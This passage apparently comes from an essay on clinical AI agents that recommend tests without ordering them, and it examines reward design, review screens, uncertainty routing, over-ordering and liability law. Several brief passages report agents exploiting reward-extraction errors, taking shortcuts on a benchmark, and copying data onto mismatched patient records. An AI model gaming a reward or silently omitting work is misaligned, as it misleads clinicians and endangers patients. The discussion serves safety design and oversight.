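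None of these rewards compares the tests an agent orders with the ones it has said the patient needs. Giving the agent a point for each requested test that it orders could encourage unnecessary testing, because an agent that requested and ordered ten tests would score five times as much as one that needed only two. Subtracting a point for each missing order could discourage the agent from requesting tests the patient needs, because it could avoid every penalty by requesting none.

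Gao and colleagues' reward offers a way around both problems. Its match score rewards the agent for ordering the tests in the reference, and its cost penalty discourages extra ones. Developers could add a penalty for every test the agent tells the patient she needs but never orders. They would have to extract these recommendations from the conversation, though, and agents tend to learn to exploit errors in a reward. If the extraction program overlooked phrases such as "we should look at your pancreas", the agent might learn to use them instead of ordering lipase.

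## Human review of missing and unnecessary orders

Even a well-trained agent will leave out some orders, so hospitals need people to catch the omissions. Requiring a clinician to approve each order the agent tries to place can stop unnecessary orders, but it does little about missing ones, because the clinician sees only the orders the agent submits.

### What an approval queue leaves out

Suppose the agent treating the 58-year-old with abdominal pain writes that she needs lipase, a liver panel, calcium and an ultrasound now, but drafts orders only for the first two. The night doctor opens the approval queue, finds two sensible drafts and signs both. The queue is now empty, and the note reads as if all four tests were under way. To spot the omission, the doctor would have to compare the tests in the note with the orders, and do this for every patient.

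Few people would keep checking requested tests for missing orders if omissions were rare. The MedicalOS counts suggest a 3% shortfall, at which a reviewer would check about 33 requested tests for each missing order. People also tend to trust automated output that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. Zheng, Chua and colleagues cite evaluations in which clinical agents induced this bias even in physicians with AI training.

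A better screen would show requested tests beside placed orders, using the list from the reconciliation check described earlier. It would also show who has to act next and by when. At 02:15, with invented times, hers might look like this:

| Requested test | Order | Who acts next | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipase | Active | Laboratory, then the night doctor | 03:15 |
| Liver panel | Active | Laboratory, then the night doctor | 03:15 |
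| Calcium | None | Agent, to order it or withdraw it with a reason | 02:20 |
| Ultrasound | None | Night doctor, to book it | 03:00 |

The deadline lets the software sort overdue items to the top. The screen should show who is responsible for each item, and when that person's shift ends, the software should prompt a named successor to accept the task. The lipase row should stay open until someone has read the result.

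Radiology departments have a similar problem. A radiologist often recommends another scan in a report, and a different doctor has to order it. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention* describes one remedy, a tool called ARRC, which requires the radiologist to enter the type of scan, a time frame and a reason. It emails the referring doctor, flags the recommendation in the doctor's record inbox, and tracks whether the doctor accepts it and whether the scan takes place.

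The hospital encouraged radiologists to use ARRC but didn't require it, and the tool was separate from their dictation software, so they could still write a recommendation in the report without using ARRC. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* (Aunger, Yip and colleagues, 2025) includes a before-and-after comparison of the tool. The share of reports that gave all three details rose from 14% to 46%, so more than half were still incomplete.

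### How often people complete recommended tests

Tests also get missed under doctors' care, but most of the available figures cover a later step than the execution rate does. They measure how often patients get a test after a doctor orders it.

*Test Ordering and Completion During Virtual vs In-Person Annual Visits* (Ganguli, Daley and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,547 check-ups at a large health system in New England. *Completion of Recommended Tests and Referrals in Telehealth vs In-Person Visits* (Zhong, Amat and colleagues, 2023) followed 4,133 orders for colonoscopies, heart stress tests and skin-lesion referrals at two primary-care sites in Boston.

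| Study | What the doctor ordered | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Laboratory tests available on site, in-person visit | 93.7% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Mammograms and bowel-cancer screening, in-person visit | 63.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Colonoscopies, stress tests and skin referrals, in-person visit | 58.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The same, telehealth visit | 42.6% |

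The time limits ranged from 45 days for a stress test to a year for a colonoscopy. In the Boston clinics, most patients had to book the test themselves by phone, and nobody reminded them.

Patients usually get a blood test if they can have it before leaving the building, but they often miss tests that need a separate appointment. The 58-year-old is already in hospital, so her lipase test will probably get done once someone orders it, and the main danger is that no one does. For colonoscopies, even if an agent had a perfect execution rate, around half of its patients might still go without the test.

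One hospital's hepatitis C screening programme offers a rough comparison between ordering a test and leaving it to a later step. Alerts in the record prompted doctors to offer screening, either by ordering the blood test directly or by referring the patient to a health check-up. According to *Differences among specialists in using the Electronic Medical Record alert system*, 88.4% of patients with a direct order completed the test, compared with 7.2% of those with a referral. Doctors chose which patients to refer, and a referral required more of the patient, so the order alone can't explain the whole difference.

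*A randomized trial of mailed outreach with behavioral economic interventions* avoids the problem of doctors' choices through random assignment. Among patients due for liver-cancer surveillance, 59.4% of those who received a letter and an imaging order had a scan within six months, compared with 32.8% under usual care. Because the letter and order came together, the trial can't separate their effects.

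The best evidence on tracking comes from studies of lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that are usually harmless but occasionally cancerous. Guidelines recommend repeat scans, which someone has to remember to arrange months later. In the studies that Aunger and colleagues reviewed, 37% to 90% of patients completed follow-up with a tracking system, compared with 21% to 65% without one. The ranges overlap because the clinics started with very different follow-up rates and defined completion differently.

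Only one of these tracking systems was tested in a randomised trial. Its software read radiology reports to find patients who needed more imaging, then organised the follow-up and sent reminders. The follow-up completion rate was 70%, compared with 54% in a control group that got a single text message. The other studies provide weaker evidence. Aunger and colleagues reviewed studies of these systems and other kinds of intervention, and rated 20 of the 21 non-randomised studies as having a serious or critical risk of bias.

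They also suggest that systems with automatic reminders for overdue scans may work better. On average, follow-up was 2.18 times as high with these systems as without them, compared with 1.52 times for systems that lacked reminders. But the first average covers only three studies, and one of them, with 200 patients, reported a ratio of 3.46. Without that study, the average falls to about 1.54, nearly the same as for systems without reminders.

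How a reminder reaches people can also matter. In another trial in the review, 60% of patients completed follow-up after a phone call, 53% under usual care, and only 36% after a message in an online portal. Hospitals shouldn't assume that a software notice makes a missing order safe.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a doctor

Reviewing every patient takes time, so a hospital might have clinicians review only the cases in which the agent seems unreliable. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang (not the Zhang of the cancer-guideline study), Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested a way to pick these cases, using an agent that runs on a hospital's own computers so that patient data stays in the building. They ran the agent five times on each case and measured how closely the five diagnoses agreed.

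Software turned the text of each diagnosis into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity over all ten pairs of runs:

```
consistency =  average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of runs,
               limited to the range from 0 to 1
```

The main test used GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 551 emergency cases covering seven diseases. The consistency score had an AUC of 0.860, which means that a randomly chosen correctly diagnosed case would have a higher score than a randomly chosen wrongly diagnosed case 86% of the time. The probability that the model assigned to its own words had a lower AUC, 0.747.

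Zhang and colleagues then simulated a rule under which the agent handles a case alone if its score is at least 0.90.

| Who decides | Cases | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 272 | 269 | 3 |
| Clinician reviews | 279 | 230 | 49 |

The agent kept 49.4% of the cases and diagnosed 98.9% of them correctly. It made three errors, which are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Clinicians had to review the remaining cases, just over half of the total, although the agent had diagnosed 82% of those correctly. Running the agent five times also used about five times as many tokens as running it once.

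The method did less well on harder cases from published reports. With a different model, Qwen-3.5, the best threshold kept 32.0% of the cases at 89.9% accuracy. In some of the remaining errors, the agent settled on the same familiar but wrong explanation in run after run, so agreement between runs couldn't reveal the mistake.

Agreement on a diagnosis is even less informative about orders. The score compares only the diagnosis text, and Zhang and colleagues didn't model the record-system connection an agent would use to place real orders. Suppose the agent diagnoses the 58-year-old with gallstone pancreatitis in all five runs. It orders lipase every time and calcium in three runs, and it recommends an ultrasound every time without ordering it. Her consistency score would be close to 1, so the hospital wouldn't have a clinician review her case, even though a clinician would be the person most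 likely to notice the missing ultrasound.

A hospital could also compare the orders across runs. This would flag the calcium test, which the agent ordered in only some runs, but miss the ultrasound, which all five runs left out. Both patterns probably occur. Bellibatlu and colleagues' small models often placed an order in one run and not in the next, while GPT-5.5 appears to have failed 38 of the PhysicianBench tasks in all three attempts. Only one run could be allowed to write to the live record, or the patient might end up with five lipase orders.

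Scale AI's *Clinicare Bench* also shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent did the work properly. When its developers discounted answers that agents had reached through shortcuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from among the leaders to near the bottom of the systems it competed with.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a medical model, MedGemma, as a critic. Before submitting a diagnosis, the agent could ask it to point out weaknesses and dangerous alternatives. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, a difference of about seven cases in 551, so the critic may have had no effect. It reviewed possible diagnoses but never compared the agent's plan with its orders. A critic that made only that comparison might do better, as Ghafouri's rule-based program did with deleted calls.

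### Why not order everything the agent recommends?

If software automatically ordered every test the agent recommended, the execution rate would be 100%, but patients would also get the tests that the agent should not have recommended.

In a study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran of the Technion and colleagues at Stanford compared the cost of care plans written by AI systems and by physicians. They gave the AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asked each system to write a plan. Other language models then extracted the orders from the AI plans and from the treating physicians' documented plans, and the researchers priced those orders at 2026 Medicare rates. The study included 24 systems, some of them built for medicine, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). TechTarget's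 *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) gives results for the 20 general-purpose systems.

| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| All recommended care | $97 | $314 |

Tests accounted for $105 of the $217 difference, and most of the rest came from specialist referrals. Even the cheapest system averaged $209 per visit. The medical systems' orders cost no less than those of the general systems. Telling the systems to save money narrowed the gap but did not close it.

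Most of the extra testing came from visits in which the doctor had ordered no tests, about two-thirds of the total. Each system added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, according to TechTarget, often a standard set such as a blood count, a metabolic panel and a thyroid test. Stanford Health Policy says every system recommended testing in these visits, which must therefore mean in some of them rather than all.

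The comparison may overstate the excess, because a physician can order a test without mentioning it in the note, and the study would count it as never ordered. But only a very large number of undocumented orders could explain a threefold difference. The doctors had also seen the patients, while the systems had only text. Some of the extra care was useful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included orders that the physician had left out. The researchers conclude that a clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order.

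In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small open model suggested PET-CT scans for several cancer patients and never recommended palliative treatment, proposing wider investigation instead. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* describes how an unnecessary scan can reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to more scans, biopsies and worry.

Doctors also order unnecessary tests. In a UK audit, *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, clinicians who reviewed past primary-care tests judged about a quarter partly or wholly unnecessary, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to match doctors. Withholding tests by default is also unsafe. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a benchmark of 100 cases in which a baseline that recommended nothing made 29 severely harmful errors. Hospitals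 need a person or a rule to identify the useful recommendations, based on what each result could change.

Automatic ordering also risks testing the wrong patient. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a study from October 2025, tested whether agents notice mixed-up records. Each agent received ten emergency visits that supposedly belonged to one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes into that patient's record. It could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers tampered with one visit by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number, or altering the age.

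Across six models and 1.2 million tool calls, the agents mostly copied the codes anyway. GPT-4.1 flagged a swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it left out some responses in 12.6% of cases. These models are old and were instructed to copy codes, so newer agents explicitly instructed to check identity might do much better.

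If an agent orders the 58-year-old's lipase on another patient's record, one patient has a missing order and the other an unnecessary one. The approval queue would show a properly formed lipase order under the wrong name, and a busy doctor might sign it. Hospitals shouldn't rely on the model to prevent this. The harness can set the patient identifier when the run begins, so the model never fills in that field. It can also compare names, record numbers and birth dates before it sends anything.

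### Approval, standing permission and later review

A hospital can have a clinician approve each order before it takes effect, let the agent order certain low-risk tests by itself, or let it order freely and review the results later. Each arrangement provides some of the safeguards that Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) call for in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*: limited permissions, records that people can audit, ways to recover from errors, and a way to reach a human.

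| Arrangement | Unnecessary orders | Missing orders | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each order | A clinician can stop them | Invisible unless the screen lists requests too | Delay, and the clinician's attention |
| Standing permission for listed tests | The list and its conditions limit them | Still possible, but no draft waits for a signature | Routine over-testing |
| Review afterwards | Too late for the patient who had the test | A clinician can find them, perhaps in time | Some patients wait for the review |

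Requiring approval makes more sense for tests that are expensive, invasive or hard to undo, such as a CT scan with contrast dye, than for a lipase test at two in the morning. If an agent drafts orders for five tests for each of 20 patients, the night doctor has 100 drafts to sign. She may start signing them without reading them, and patients wait for each test until she signs its order.

Hospitals already let nurses take certain blood tests under a written protocol, and an agent could be given similar permission to order tests. The permission should depend on the reason for the test, such as lipase for new upper abdominal pain, and limit how often the agent can repeat it. A list of cheap, safe tests wouldn't be enough, because it would include the blood counts and metabolic panels that inflated the AI plans in the *NEJM AI* study. Telling the agent plainly that ordering the permitted tests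 is its job would also help if some orders are missing because the agent defers to doctors.

Later review works only if it happens while the test can still help. That means within an hour or so for the 58-year-old, while a monthly check could be enough for a lung nodule. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* describes a manageable way to do such reviews. Out of 4,911 imaging studies from one primary-care clinic, 532 reports contained a recommendation. Software and staff identified the recommended actions that nobody had completed in time, so an internist had to read only those cases. The internist decided whether each patient still needed follow-up and, if so, referred the case back to the patient's own doctor.

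I would combine all three. The agent could order the lipase, liver panel and calcium under standing permission but would need a signature before ordering a CT. Screening open requests would catch the ultrasound. Clinicians would then read a random sample of finished cases, including ones with no open requests, to find tests that the extraction software missed or that the agent withdrew for a bad reason. Nobody has compared these arrangements in a trial with clinical agents, so choosing the right mix is a judgement for now.

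### Advice and devices in US and EU law

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) lists three US federal agencies that regulate health AI. One of them, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides which software counts as a medical device.

Congress drew the line between advice and devices in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA issued its current guidance on it in 2026. Decision-support software falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

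- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

An agent could meet these conditions if it writes "she needs a lipase test", explains why, and leaves the decision to a doctor. An agent that places the order itself is less likely to meet them, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. A draft order that a doctor must sign is closer to advice, provided the doctor can see the reasons and has time to consider them. Whether an agent meets the conditions also depends heavily on what the developer intends the product to do.

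This gives developers a reason to limit their agents to advice. A person then has to place or sign every order, and a recommendation that nobody follows up is lost. The rule protects patients from orders that no doctor has considered, but it doesn't ensure that a doctor considers every recommendation.

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties for "high-risk" systems, but these don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency. The new date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. An agent that diagnoses patients and orders tests would most likely fall under the later date. Until then, it still has to comply with the EU's existing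 rules for medical devices.

Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must keep logs, and trained people must be able to oversee it, override it and guard against automation bias. The logs would help an investigator tell a rejected order from one the agent never attempted. But the power to override an output is of little use when the agent fails to produce one. A hospital could satisfy much of the oversight duty with an approval queue, even though the queue wouldn't show orders the agent failed to place.

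### Who answers for a missing order

An agent can't be sued or lose a licence, so responsibility falls on the clinician, the hospital or the developer. Neither US nor EU law has a specific rule for a test that an agent recommended and nobody ordered, so liability will usually depend on ordinary negligence and product law, and on what each party had agreed to do. Medical Economics (2026) lists liability among the biggest obstacles to using AI in practice.

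If the agent only advises, the clinician in charge of the patient is most likely to be held responsible for the omission. A doctor who signs a note that includes "check lipase urgently" has adopted that plan, and a court could reasonably ask why she didn't make sure someone ordered the test. Her hospital may share the blame as her employer, or because the screen it gave her made the omission nearly impossible to see.

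If the hospital has told the agent to place the orders and no doctor reads the note, it's much harder to blame an individual clinician. The hospital chose this arrangement and should have had a check for missing orders. The developer may be liable if the product was defective, for instance if it displayed a test as ordered when the server had rejected the order. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

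An explicit handover would establish whether booking the ultrasound is the night doctor's job. Contracts can divide the cost between a hospital and a developer, but they don't assign that task. If the software prompts her to accept the ultrasound and she does so at 02:20, the record shows that booking it is her task. If she declines or doesn't respond, the software should prompt another named doctor before the deadline passes.
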